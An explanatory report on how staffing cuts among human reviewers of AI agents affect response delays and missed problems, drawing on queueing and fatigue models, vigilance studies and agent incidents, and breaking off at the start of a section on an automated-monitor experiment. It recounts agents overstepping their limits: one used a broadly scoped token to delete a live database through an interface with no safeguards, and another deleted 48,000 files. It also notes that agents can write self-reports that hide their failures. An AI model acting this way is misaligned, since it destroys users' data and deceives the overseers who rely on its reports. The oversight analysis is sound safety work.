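# Staffing cuts and response latency in human oversight of AI systems

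## What counts as a slow or missed response in the oversight of AI agents

Human oversight of AI agents means that people watch, approve or check what an AI system does while it carries out a task. Companies and public bodies rely on it to stop harmful actions before the damage becomes permanent. Oversight takes staff time, so an organisation may try to use fewer people per agent, either to save money or to run more agents with the staff it has. The effect on safety depends on how quickly the remaining people notice and stop problems, and how many they fail to stop at all.

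An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by acting on software or the physical world. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the core of such a system as a loop in which a language model produces a plan, the software around it turns the plan into commands and runs them, and the results go back to the model. If a chatbot suggests a command that deletes a file, a person still has to type it, whereas an agent runs the command itself.

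A reviewer is a person who watches, approves or checks the actions of an agent. The term also covers people who do the equivalent job in other fields, such as nurses who watch patients, air traffic controllers and content moderators. An agent's reviewer is often its user. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, about the agents they use at work. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out plans with it, watched it run and checked its results, all on top of their ordinary jobs. A company can therefore lose reviewers without cutting any job with "oversight" in its title.

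### An agent deletes a database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that serves car rental firms. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It then deleted the storage volume that held the live data at Railway, the company's cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took about nine seconds and had no confirmation step.

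In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave it access to everything in the customer's account. The agent sent the delete command to an older API, which ran it immediately and offered no undo. Volumes deleted through Railway's web dashboard, which people normally use, were kept for 48 hours. Crane described 30 hours of disruption. Railway restored the data from backups about 30 minutes after its chief executive heard from him.

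The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. An employee watching the screen would have had nine seconds to see the command, work out that the string meant the live database, and stop the agent.

### The timeline of a response

That imagined employee's response has the same stages as any other. A problem begins at time t₀. At t₁, someone or something notices it. At t₂, a reviewer judges what it is and what to do about it. At t₃, an action takes effect against it.

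Detection latency is the time from the start of the problem until a reviewer or a monitor detects it (t₁ − t₀). Response latency is the time until an effective action, and people measure it from either the start of the problem (t₃ − t₀) or the alert. If an agent begins corrupting records at 9:00, an alert goes off at 11:00 and an engineer halts the agent at 11:05, the response latency is five minutes from the alert and 125 minutes from the start. A team that reports only the time from the alert can appear to respond quickly even when problems go undetected for hours.

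Delays also occur between noticing a problem and acting on it. Escalation means passing an action or a case to a human reviewer for a decision, and a case can take a long time to reach someone with the power to fix the problem. If Crane's figures are right, the repair at PocketOS took half an hour of a 30-hour disruption, and most of the remaining time seems to have been spent reaching the person who could order it.

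Whether a latency is good enough depends on the reversibility window, the time in which an action can still be stopped or undone. If the window has length W, a reviewer has caught the problem only when t₃ − t₀ is no greater than W. Later detection counts as a miss, however alert the reviewer was. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking a person after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software releases, where a checkpoint after an irreversible deployment can only document the result.

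The miss rate is the share of real problems that reviewers do not catch, or catch too late to make a difference. If agents make 100 harmful changes, and reviewers notice 90 but act too late on 30 of those, the miss rate is 40 per cent. Counting only the unnoticed changes would put it at 10 per cent.

The same reviewer can have very different miss rates in different systems, because systems differ in how long they leave to stop or undo an action. Someone who needs 25 seconds to notice, judge and stop a deletion will miss every deletion that becomes permanent in nine seconds, but will have nearly two days to spare if the provider keeps the data for 48 hours. Railway has since changed the older interface so that it too keeps deleted data for 48 hours, which lowers the miss rate without making reviewers faster. When the window is a few seconds, even a full team will usually be too late, so cutting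 staff changes little. When it is two days, a smaller team may still respond in time. Cuts will probably do the most damage when the window is about as long as reviewers usually take.

The response window is sometimes hard to identify, though. The deletion at PocketOS looked final to the customer because the command also made the backups appear unavailable, but Railway still had off-site copies. A day later, there was still time to save the data, but it was too late to prevent the hours in which rental firms could not work normally. A miss rate therefore means little unless whoever reports it specifies which harm it counts.

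A second difficulty is that nobody can count the problems that went unnoticed. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the real requests and recording how many the reviewers catch. Because the number of planted errors is known, evaluators can calculate the share missed, but only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

A false alarm is an alert or escalation about something harmless. Even an accurate alert system can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions in a day, 10 of them harmful, and the alert system flags all 10 along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 110 alerts, of which about 100 are false. Each false alarm takes time a reviewer could have spent on a real problem, so false alarms can raise the miss rate as well as the cost of review.

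### Approval gates and live monitoring

The effect of a slow review depends on whether the agent waits for it. At an approval gate, the agent stops until a reviewer allows the action. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then resumes accordingly. Under live monitoring, the agent keeps acting while a reviewer watches and can step in.

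| | Approval gate | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| While the reviewer is busy | The agent waits | The agent carries on |
| Cost of a slow reviewer | Delayed work | Harm that continues or spreads |
| Typical route to a miss | The reviewer approves a harmful action | The reviewer notices or acts too late |

If a reviewer takes ten minutes to answer at a gate, the company loses ten minutes of the agent's work. Under live monitoring, far shorter delays can do serious damage. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the agent deleted files at a steady pace, a reviewer who took 20 seconds to stop it would have lost roughly 9,000 of them.

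For this reason, the gate is often the obvious choice for a thinly staffed team when actions are irreversible, but delay puts pressure on people. *Agent-Native Applications* notes that review can get worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. A reviewer with 40 requests waiting and colleagues asking where their work is has a strong incentive to click "approve". Management may also respond by sending fewer kinds of action to the gate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns of this incentive and proposes that the software hold only the risky action and whatever depends on it while the rest of the plan continues. In some tasks, waiting is itself harmful, for instance when an agent is trying to contain a break-in to a computer network.

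A gate also covers only the actions that pass through it. Railway's dashboard already had protections, but the PocketOS agent bypassed them by calling an interface that had none, so more reviewers at the dashboard would have made no difference.

Many organisations mix the two arrangements. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and then stops to ask a person. The signal may come from an automated monitor, software (often an AI model) that checks the agent's actions and blocks or escalates some of them. Flagged actions then go to an approval gate, while the rest proceed without human review. A miss can occur because the monitor raised no flag or because the reviewer made the wrong decision, and hiring more reviewers helps only with reviewer errors.

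Review after the fact is even easier to staff, because a person can do it whenever there is time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that such review cannot be enough on its own when an agent sends emails to outsiders, moves money or changes live databases, if the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would be unacceptable.

### What a staffing cut changes

Load per reviewer is the number of items or agents that one reviewer must handle in a given time. It rises when an organisation cuts staff or when the agents do more. If ten reviewers receive 600 escalations an hour, the load is 60 each. At 40 seconds per decision, each reviewer is busy for 40 minutes of the hour. Utilisation, the share of reviewers' total working capacity that incoming work takes up, is then 67 per cent. Either halving the team or doubling the escalations would raise it to 133 per cent.

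No team can work at 133 per cent for long. Requests pile up, reviewers spend less time on each one, or some actions go through unchecked. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow, and note that it can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. They propose a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

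A staff cut raises utilisation just as busier agents do, but it can also remove expertise. The person who leaves may be the only one who knew that a volume with an unhelpful name held the live data. The remaining reviewers may then need 50 seconds for a decision that used to take 40, which raises the halved team's utilisation to 167 per cent, or they may decide just as quickly but be wrong more often. Their own expertise can also fade. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers who handle only rare anomalies may lose their feel for what a system normally does, because automation has taken over the routine work that maintained that feel. A company that replaces half its reviewers with an automated monitor could have both problems.

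European law leaves the size of the oversight team almost entirely to the organisation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use, including by spotting anomalies, overriding outputs and halting the system. It sets no response time and no general staffing number. Its only staffing number is for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26, as shown on the Commission's *Article 26* page, requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under the amended Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, these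 duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns regulated products.

### Evidence from other kinds of watching

Nobody appears to have published the direct experiment, which would run the same agents under teams of different sizes and count the problems each team misses. Other fields have long employed people to watch for problems, and their staffing has varied enough, and left enough records, to be informative. Hospitals keep rosters alongside records of patients' checks and deaths. Air accident investigators reconstruct events in detail, including who was on duty and what else those people were handling. Content moderation resembles agent oversight in its volume and its heavy use of automated filters, and some platforms have cut their moderation staff sharply.

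None of the three is a close copy.

| | AI agents | Hospital wards | Air traffic control | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of events | Often seconds; some errors lie hidden for weeks | Often hours of worsening signs, sometimes minutes | Minutes, or seconds near a runway | Minutes to days as a post spreads |
| Rarity of problems | Probably rare per action, but agents take very many actions | Uncommon at any one check, familiar on any ward | Very rare | A small share of all posts, a large share of the reviewers' queue |
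| Can staff turn work away? | Usually: operators can pause agents, at a cost | Partly: planned operations can wait, emergencies cannot | Partly: departures can wait, aircraft in flight must land | Seldom: posts keep arriving and may stay visible while they wait |
| Can the watched party hide faults? | Yes: an agent's account of its actions can be false | Rarely on purpose, though some illness shows few signs | Rarely: radar gives an independent check | Yes: users disguise banned material |

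Because of this difference in speed, hospital findings are a better guide to slow agent failures, such as a gradual corruption of records, than to fast ones, such as a nine-second deletion. A check that comes 20 minutes late is often harmless on a ward, but in live monitoring of a coding agent the same delay could be many times longer than the reversibility window.

The row on turning work away shows an advantage for agent oversight, because a company short of reviewers can switch off some of its agents, while a hospital short of nurses still has to care for its patients. The company may be unwilling to do this, since it probably cut the reviewers to get more work done for less money.

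Agent oversight differs most from work on hospital wards and in control towers in that agents can produce reports that conceal their failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes this risk among the reasons oversight is hard. A nurse can remeasure a patient's blood pressure without relying on what the patient says, but a reviewer short of time who reads only the agent's own summary may find nothing wrong. Checking the underlying logs takes longer, and a reviewer whose workload has just doubled is likely to skip it.

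## Queueing and fatigue models of what happens when reviewers are removed

Escalations arrive irregularly, so some have to wait for a reviewer even when the team has enough total hours to handle them all. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates waiting time to team size. Its standard models assume that reviewers never make mistakes, while fatigue models let accuracy fall as work accumulates.

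### The M/M/c queue

The usual starting point for modelling a team of reviewers is the M/M/c queue, also called Erlang C. Escalations arrive randomly and independently at an average rate of λ per hour and join a single line, which c equally capable reviewers handle in order. Each reviewer completes an average of μ reviews per hour. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The line settles into a steady pattern of growing and shrinking only if utilisation, λ/(cμ), is below 1.

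Suppose 100 escalations arrive in an hour and each takes three minutes. One reviewer can handle 20 an hour, so the work would keep a = 100/20 = 5 reviewers busy all the time. The Erlang C formula gives P, the probability that a new escalation finds every reviewer occupied:

P = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

With six reviewers, X is 130.2 and the other terms add up to 91.4, so P = 130.2/221.6, or 59 per cent. The mean wait is then

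mean wait = P/(cμ − λ)

The denominator of that fraction is the team's spare capacity. Six reviewers can do 120 reviews an hour and receive 100, so their spare capacity is 20 reviews an hour. The fraction is then 0.59/20 of an hour, or about 106 seconds.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Share waiting over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 10 seconds | 2% |
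| 7 | 71% | 32% | 29 seconds | 9% |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 106 seconds | 30% |
| 5 | 100% | No steady value | Grows without limit | No steady value |

Going from eight reviewers to seven adds 19 seconds to the mean wait, and going from seven to six adds another 77. Five reviewers have just enough capacity for the average workload, but the backlog keeps growing because idle time in quiet spells can't be saved for busy ones. With four, the backlog grows by about 20 reviews an hour and reaches 160 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Removing a reviewer does more harm when the team has less spare capacity, so a manager who sees no harm from one removal cannot infer that the next will be harmless too.

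The cost of delay can rise as the delay grows. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) uses a similar queue for tasks that an AI system passes to human experts, and in its model each additional task in the queue costs at least as much as the one before it.

The mean wait depends on team size as well as utilisation. A team of 60 that receives 1,000 escalations an hour has the same 83 per cent utilisation as a team of six that receives 100, but its mean wait is only about two seconds, because among 60 people someone is nearly always about to finish. Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, give a staffing rule that reflects this. If the work would fully occupy L people, a manager typically needs L plus some multiple of √L, so a team with ten times the work needs only about three times as many spare people. A company that splits its 60 reviewers into ten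 groups of six, each with its own queue, raises the mean wait from two seconds to 106 without dismissing anyone.

### Comparing the wait with the reversibility window

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for the software that runs an AI agent, in which some rules block an action outright and others send it to a human reviewer. It models the review queue as M/M/c and compares the mean wait with the action's reversibility window. If the wait is longer, human oversight fails even though the queue is stable. The organisation then has to add reviewers, change the rule that triggers escalation, or block that kind of action.

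The comparison is a useful minimum, but a team can pass it and still be late much of the time. Six reviewers with a mean wait of 106 seconds pass the test for a two-minute window, although 30 per cent of escalations wait longer than that. The wait also ends when a reviewer picks up the case, and the decision still takes three minutes on average. Adding the review time to the wait gives the share of decisions that come too late:

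| Reviewers | Later than 2 minutes | Later than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 51% | 4% |
| 8 | 55% | 4% |
| 7 | 59% | 5% |
| 6 | 71% | 11% |

With a two-minute window, the review itself causes most of the lateness, and a screen that shows reviewers the relevant facts sooner might help more than extra staff. With a ten-minute window, cutting from eight reviewers to seven hardly changes the share of late decisions, but cutting from seven to six more than doubles it.

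An organisation can also shorten the queue by escalating less. Besanson suggests giving the agent's planner a summary of the rules so that it proposes fewer actions that need human review, and argues that this can help more than adding staff when the queue is saturated. The arithmetic gives this some support. If escalations fall from 100 an hour to 50, the mean wait with six reviewers is about 2.4 seconds. Matching that at 100 an hour would take nine or ten reviewers. Escalating less is safe only if the actions that no longer reach a reviewer are harmless or never happen.

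### When nobody answers in time

Software that asks for approval needs a rule for when no one answers. SARC uses default-deny, which treats an action as refused if no reviewer can deal with the escalation within the time allowed. In Besanson's worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a procurement manager and then lapses. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing the actions of AI systems, recommends the same rule for approval requests and requires it for actions on hold until more information arrives. It also limits how many actions can be on hold in a session, and the system must refuse new ones once it reaches that limit.

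The opposite rule, default-allow, lets an action proceed if no one responds. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that if users of its coding agent Jules navigate away, a timer will eventually approve the plan. Cognition's coding agent Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback by default before proceeding with its plan. Automated checks can follow the same rule when they fail. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a policy product that, by default, lets an agent's call run and logs an alert when the automated policy service doesn't respond. The product's documentation recommends refusing the call instead for any role whose rules are meant to be binding.

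Default-allow is easy to defend when the work is reversible. Jules works on a copy of the user's code in a virtual machine, so an unread plan will probably waste some computing time at worst. For riskier actions, Besanson objects that default-allow turns escalation into "a no-op under load", meaning that escalation has no effect when reviewers are busiest.

Default-allow also hides the effect of a staff cut. If 100 escalations arrive each hour and four reviewers can handle 80, at least 20 must time out. Under default-deny, those actions are blocked, and the people waiting for them will complain. Under default-allow, they go ahead unchecked, and no one has a reason to complain until something goes wrong. Wait times also look normal, because no case can wait longer than the timeout. A company that reports the mean wait but not the number of timeouts could cut half its reviewers and see little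 change in the figure.

However, automatically refusing a request can remove a precaution. The coding tool Cursor has a plan mode, in which the agent should plan before it edits anything. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, requests to switch modes expire after 15 seconds. In the case described there, the agent then receives a message that the user rejected the switch to plan mode. A reply in another thread, *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing*, acknowledges the reverse fault, in which the agent keeps working after the plan prompt times out.

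*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software around a language model, includes the option of waiting indefinitely for a person's answer and sending one reminder. The work may stall, but the system never answers for the person. If someone stops the agent while a request is open, the software in the guide withdraws the request and tells the model that nobody refused it. Telling the model this probably matters for timeouts too, because an agent that mistakes a reviewer's absence for a refusal may abandon a good plan or look for another way to do the same thing.

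### Priority queues and bursts

Reviewers can take urgent cases first. Suppose 10 of the 100 escalations each hour are urgent, and reviewers turn to these as soon as they finish their current case. With six reviewers, urgent cases wait about 19 seconds on average and routine cases about 115 seconds. With five reviewers, urgent cases would still wait only about 40 seconds, but the routine backlog would grow without limit.

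Priority therefore protects the important cases from a staff cut if the software labels them correctly. It adds no capacity, so the mean wait over all cases with six reviewers is still 106 seconds, and a dangerous action with a routine label now waits longer than it would in a single line. With five reviewers, it might wait for days. The bank call centre that Brown and colleagues studied used a milder scheme, which treated high-priority callers as if they had arrived a minute and a half earlier than they did. A routine caller who had already waited longer than that stayed ahead of a new high-priority caller.

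Bursts of escalations do more damage to a small team because the team takes longer to recover. If a faulty update causes a company's agents to send 60 extra escalations at once, the last of them waits roughly 22 minutes with eight reviewers and 30 with six. Recovery times differ much more, because the team can clear the extra cases only with its spare capacity. Eight reviewers can spare 60 reviews an hour, so they recover in about an hour. Seven need an hour and a half, and six need three hours, during which ordinary escalations also wait longer than usual. If a second burst came the same afternoon, the smaller team would still be clearing the first.

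### When accuracy depends on load

So far, a late decision has been the only kind of failure. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who also becomes less reliable with each case. The probability of a correct decision on a reviewer's ℓ-th escalation is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the number of escalations a person can handle before tiring. Up to that point the reviewer is always right. Each further case lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 per cent at 40 cases past C.

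If C = 25 and the reviewers share 100 dangerous escalations equally, four reviewers handle 25 each and miss none. Two reviewers handle 50 each, and the chance of a miss climbs from 2 to 50 per cent over each reviewer's last 25 cases. Each can expect to miss 6.5, which is 13 per cent of the total between them. A single reviewer can expect 16.4 misses between the 26th case and the 65th, and 28 more among the remaining 35, where reliability is at its minimum, for a total of about 44 per cent. The percentages would be the same if only a few of the 100 were dangerous, as long as those few were spread evenly through the queue.

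Turan ran the formula on 125 actions of a coding agent, chosen to include many hard cases. A guard combining fixed rules with a language model scored each action's risk and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. With C = 25, escalating every action let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64 per cent of the actions let 42 per cent through. With fewer escalations, the guard passed some dangerous actions without review, but the reviewer was less tired and caught more of the others.

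The levels are less alarming than they sound, because Turan counts as dangerous every action that should have gone to a person, including many that deserved approval. The comparison between capacities is more informative. With C = 50, escalating everything let 39 per cent of these actions through, slightly less than the best possible threshold did with C = 25. On these figures, a company that halves its reviewers' capacity cannot make up the loss by tuning the threshold.

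The eight reviewers who kept the mean wait at ten seconds would each handle 100 escalations over an eight-hour shift. Under the fatigue formula, with C = 25 and no recovery during the day, they would miss 44 per cent of the dangerous ones. Six reviewers would handle 133 each and miss 53 per cent. These rates are surely too high for people who take breaks, but a team can still answer every request promptly and miss many dangerous escalations, and its waiting times would not show this.

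Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reach a similar result without assuming fatigue. Their reviewers check AI-written drafts and know that each minute on one draft delays everything behind it. The best policy is to skip any draft whose estimated chance of error is below θ/(κK), where K is the cost of an error that gets through, κ measures how quickly checking finds errors, and θ is the cost of a reviewer's time, which rises as the queue fills. In their numerical example, as risky drafts become more common, utilisation rises from 50 to 62 per cent and the threshold rises from 11 to 33 per cent. If a draft has a 30 per cent chance of error, the reviewer in the quieter setting checks it until the risk falls to about 11 per cent, while the reviewer in the busier setting lets it through unread. Removing reviewers would also raise the threshold, since it makes the remaining reviewers'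 time scarcer.

Reviewers who make errors because they are tired need rest, whereas those who are rationing their attention will become careful again as soon as the queue clears. An employer could tell which is happening by comparing error rates late in a quiet shift with error rates early in a busy one.

### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption of independent arrivals fits telephone calls well. Brown and colleagues tested it on a year of records from a bank's call center. The average rate of calls changed over the day, but within blocks as short as six minutes, calls arrived almost exactly as the theory predicts. Bank customers mostly call independently of one another, whereas a company's agents may share a model, a set of instructions and a faulty update, so they may all request help in the same minute, as robotaxis can when one event disrupts a whole fleet.

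The rate of escalations may also depend on the quality of earlier reviews. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates mixed human and AI teams in which agents escalate more often as technical debt (the accumulated defects and shortcuts in a program) builds up. If a smaller team of reviewers lets more defects through, it could face more escalations a few months later. The standard queueing model omits this effect, so it probably understates the long-run harm of a staffing cut.

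Real review times are unlikely to follow the exponential curve either. At the bank, conversations averaged 201 seconds with a standard deviation of 248, and Brown and colleagues calculate that this extra variability makes waits 26 per cent longer than Erlang C predicts. The same increase would raise the mean wait with the six reviewers from 106 seconds to about 133. If every review took exactly three minutes, the mean wait would be about 53 seconds. In the call records, busy hours also brought more customers who needed long conversations. If the same is true of agents, a team that plans for the average hour will be short of staff when reviews are both more numerous and longer.

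In the M/M/c queue, people also work at the same pace however long the line is. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) tested this on 17,000 trips by hospital porters, who move patients between departments. When load rose by 20 per cent, trips became about 3 per cent faster. Near full capacity, even a speed-up that small can shorten waits a great deal. Cutting the team from eight reviewers to six raises utilisation by a third. If reviewers responded as the porters did, each review would take about 5 per cent less time, and the mean wait with six would fall from 106 seconds to about 70.

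This speed-up is the best argument that queueing models exaggerate the harm of a cut, but it did not last. After four hours with load ten percentage points above the shift's average, trips took about 0.9 per cent longer. In the same hospital's heart and chest surgery unit, Kc and Terwiesch found that sustained overwork was associated with longer stays and higher mortality. Their measure of overwork compares a busy spell with normal load, so it cannot show how people adapt to a permanent cut.

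The study also did not record the porters' mistakes. A porter who walks faster still delivers the patient, but a reviewer may decide faster by reading less. The bank's records show that speed can be mistaken for productivity. For the first ten months of the year, 7 per cent of calls lasted under ten seconds, and the manager discovered that most of these were staff hanging up on customers to get extra rest. The share fell to 2 per cent after the bank dealt with the problem. A reviewer could similarly click "approve" without looking, which would make the queue and the average review time look better.

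The fatigue curve has the weakest support. Turan says its shape is an assumption that nobody fitted to data from real reviewers. The formula also leaves out time, so the 26th case is as tiring after three days as after one hour. It also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes when fresh, although people do.

Controlled experiments on monitoring find that performance declines over a session, and there are signs of the same decline in ordinary work. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel found that the average number of violations inspectors cite falls by 3.2 per cent with each additional inspection that day. This supports the direction of Turan's curve, but the decline begins with the second inspection, whereas the reviewer in Turan's model is perfect for the first 25 cases.

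The choice of C can change the answer to a staffing question completely. These are the shares of 100 dangerous escalations that the formula has reviewers miss:

| Cases before fatigue (C) | Four reviewers | Two reviewers | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 33% | 56% |
| 25 | 0% | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Cutting the team from four to two does no harm if C is 50, but more than triples the miss rate if C is 10. An organisation could estimate the real curve with a method Reid and colleagues propose for testing oversight. Evaluators take past cases, establish the right decisions with ample time and resources, and compare them with what reviewers catch under their normal load. They would have to repeat the comparison at several loads to find where accuracy begins to fall.

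## Controlled experiments on people watching for rare faults and dangerous agent actions

Since the 1940s, psychologists have planted faults for people to find, using clocks, flashing lights and X-ray images. Three studies from 2026 do the same with AI agents. The older body of research is much larger, and it separates the effects of watching for a long time, looking for rare faults and monitoring more machines.

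### Long watches

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began in 1943 to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. He had people watch for occasional brief targets during long laboratory sessions, and found that they detected fewer after the first half-hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on results could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to concentrate had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed.

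As a watch goes on, people take longer to detect signals and miss more of them. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock-like dial for irregular jumps while pressing buttons when a light flashed. Those who worked without interruption missed more jumps and responded more slowly to the flashes as time passed. A 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

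Researchers still disagree about why detection falls during a watch. People may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from a non-target, or they may adopt a stricter criterion, requiring more evidence before they report anything. Reviews from the 1970s mostly attributed the decline to a stricter criterion. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a clear loss of sensitivity between the start and end of a watch, with an average effect size of 0.71. Klein and Feltmate report recent doubts about that finding, partly because people who stop looking at the screen for a while can produce the same pattern in the data. The cause matters to someone running a review team because a break helps a reviewer who has stopped looking, but one whose criterion is too strict needs a reason to report doubtful cases.

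A staffing cut makes this decline worse when it removes the person who provides relief. Two people who alternate half-hours at a screen each stop before the point at which Mackworth saw detection fall. If one leaves, the other has to keep watching past that point. A cut can also speed up the work. The tasks closest to reading an agent's commands are those in which the targets are symbols and everything needed to judge them is on the screen. For these tasks, See and colleagues' analysis predicted almost no loss of sensitivity at the slowest pace and an effect of 0.5 at the fastest. For some other kinds of task, a faster pace made the loss slightly smaller.

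### Rare faults

An approval gate holds an agent's action until the reviewer responds, so a lapse of attention does less harm there than at a radar screen. But even when people work at their own pace, they miss things that seldom appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of research. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses in that experiment rose from 7 to 30 per cent when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

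Some agent failures are probably rarer than that. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 test mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the routine screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 per cent of the cases in the workflow showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer,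 and missed 12 per cent. The setting had also changed, because they knew the second session was a study. If anything, that should have made them less careful, since no patient depended on their answers.

The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms when cancer was rare (20 per cent against 27), although that difference could be chance. A drop in both correct detections and false alarms would suggest that they needed more evidence before reporting cancer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found strong support for this explanation in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which covered 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one (an effect size of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change.

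The effects measured in the laboratory may be larger than those at work. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every decision whether they had been right, feedback that reviewers of agents seldom get. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. Researchers also disagree about whether the criterion is the main cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

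Cutting staff does not in itself make harmful actions rarer, but replacing some reviewers with an automated monitor can change how often the remaining reviewers encounter them. If the monitor escalates 10 harmful actions along with about 100 harmless ones, about 9 per cent of the review queue is harmful, and the rarity effect should shrink. If the monitor instead blocks the obvious dangers and escalates only uncertain cases, reviewers may see almost no harmful actions for weeks and will probably miss a larger share of the few that reach them.

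The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

### More machines for each operator

Studies of drone pilots come closest to testing a staffing cut, because they directly vary each person's workload. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 15 drone pilots fly 40-minute simulations with one, three and five drones. Each simulation contained six planned conflicts, in which another aircraft would come too close unless the pilot acted. Pilots took an average of 12.1 seconds from the alert to their first avoiding manoeuvre with one drone,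 15.0 seconds with three and 15.2 seconds with five.

Those averages include a longer delay that occurred when two drones needed help at once, which cannot happen to a pilot who has only one. The pilots usually dealt first with the drone already on their main display and took about 30 seconds to act for the other. When an off-display drone was the only one in trouble, they took 15 seconds. The guidance on the pilots' screens marked a course in yellow if it would bring the aircraft too close within 25 to 55 seconds, and in red if sooner. A 30-second response could still be in time for a yellow conflict but too late for a red one.

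Even so, the pilots could generally keep a safe distance from other traffic with five drones, but they became much less efficient at completing their surveillance missions. Monk and colleagues had told them that safety came first, and a sound accompanied each alert. A software developer who supervises coding agents may have no alert, and the developer's manager will notice unfinished work sooner than an unread command. Under pressure, the developer may well check less in order to finish the work.

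A good display can offset a heavier workload, at least for some tasks. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, asked five experienced operators to watch the engine, communication and other readings of five drones. They first viewed one drone at a time and compared its readings with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, and tracing the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and marked abnormal readings. With this display, operators detected a fault in about five seconds on average, whether they watched five drones or ten.

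The new display helped people notice a problem sooner but not find its source any faster, and that time also counts towards response latency. Porat and colleagues concluded that one operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control only three. The same five people tested each version, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Even so, the results suggest that a company could assign more agents to each reviewer when the agents only need watching than when they need frequent decisions.

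### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on agent oversight. It compares two ways of overseeing the company's own coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user for permission before running many commands. In auto mode, an automated monitor checks each action instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

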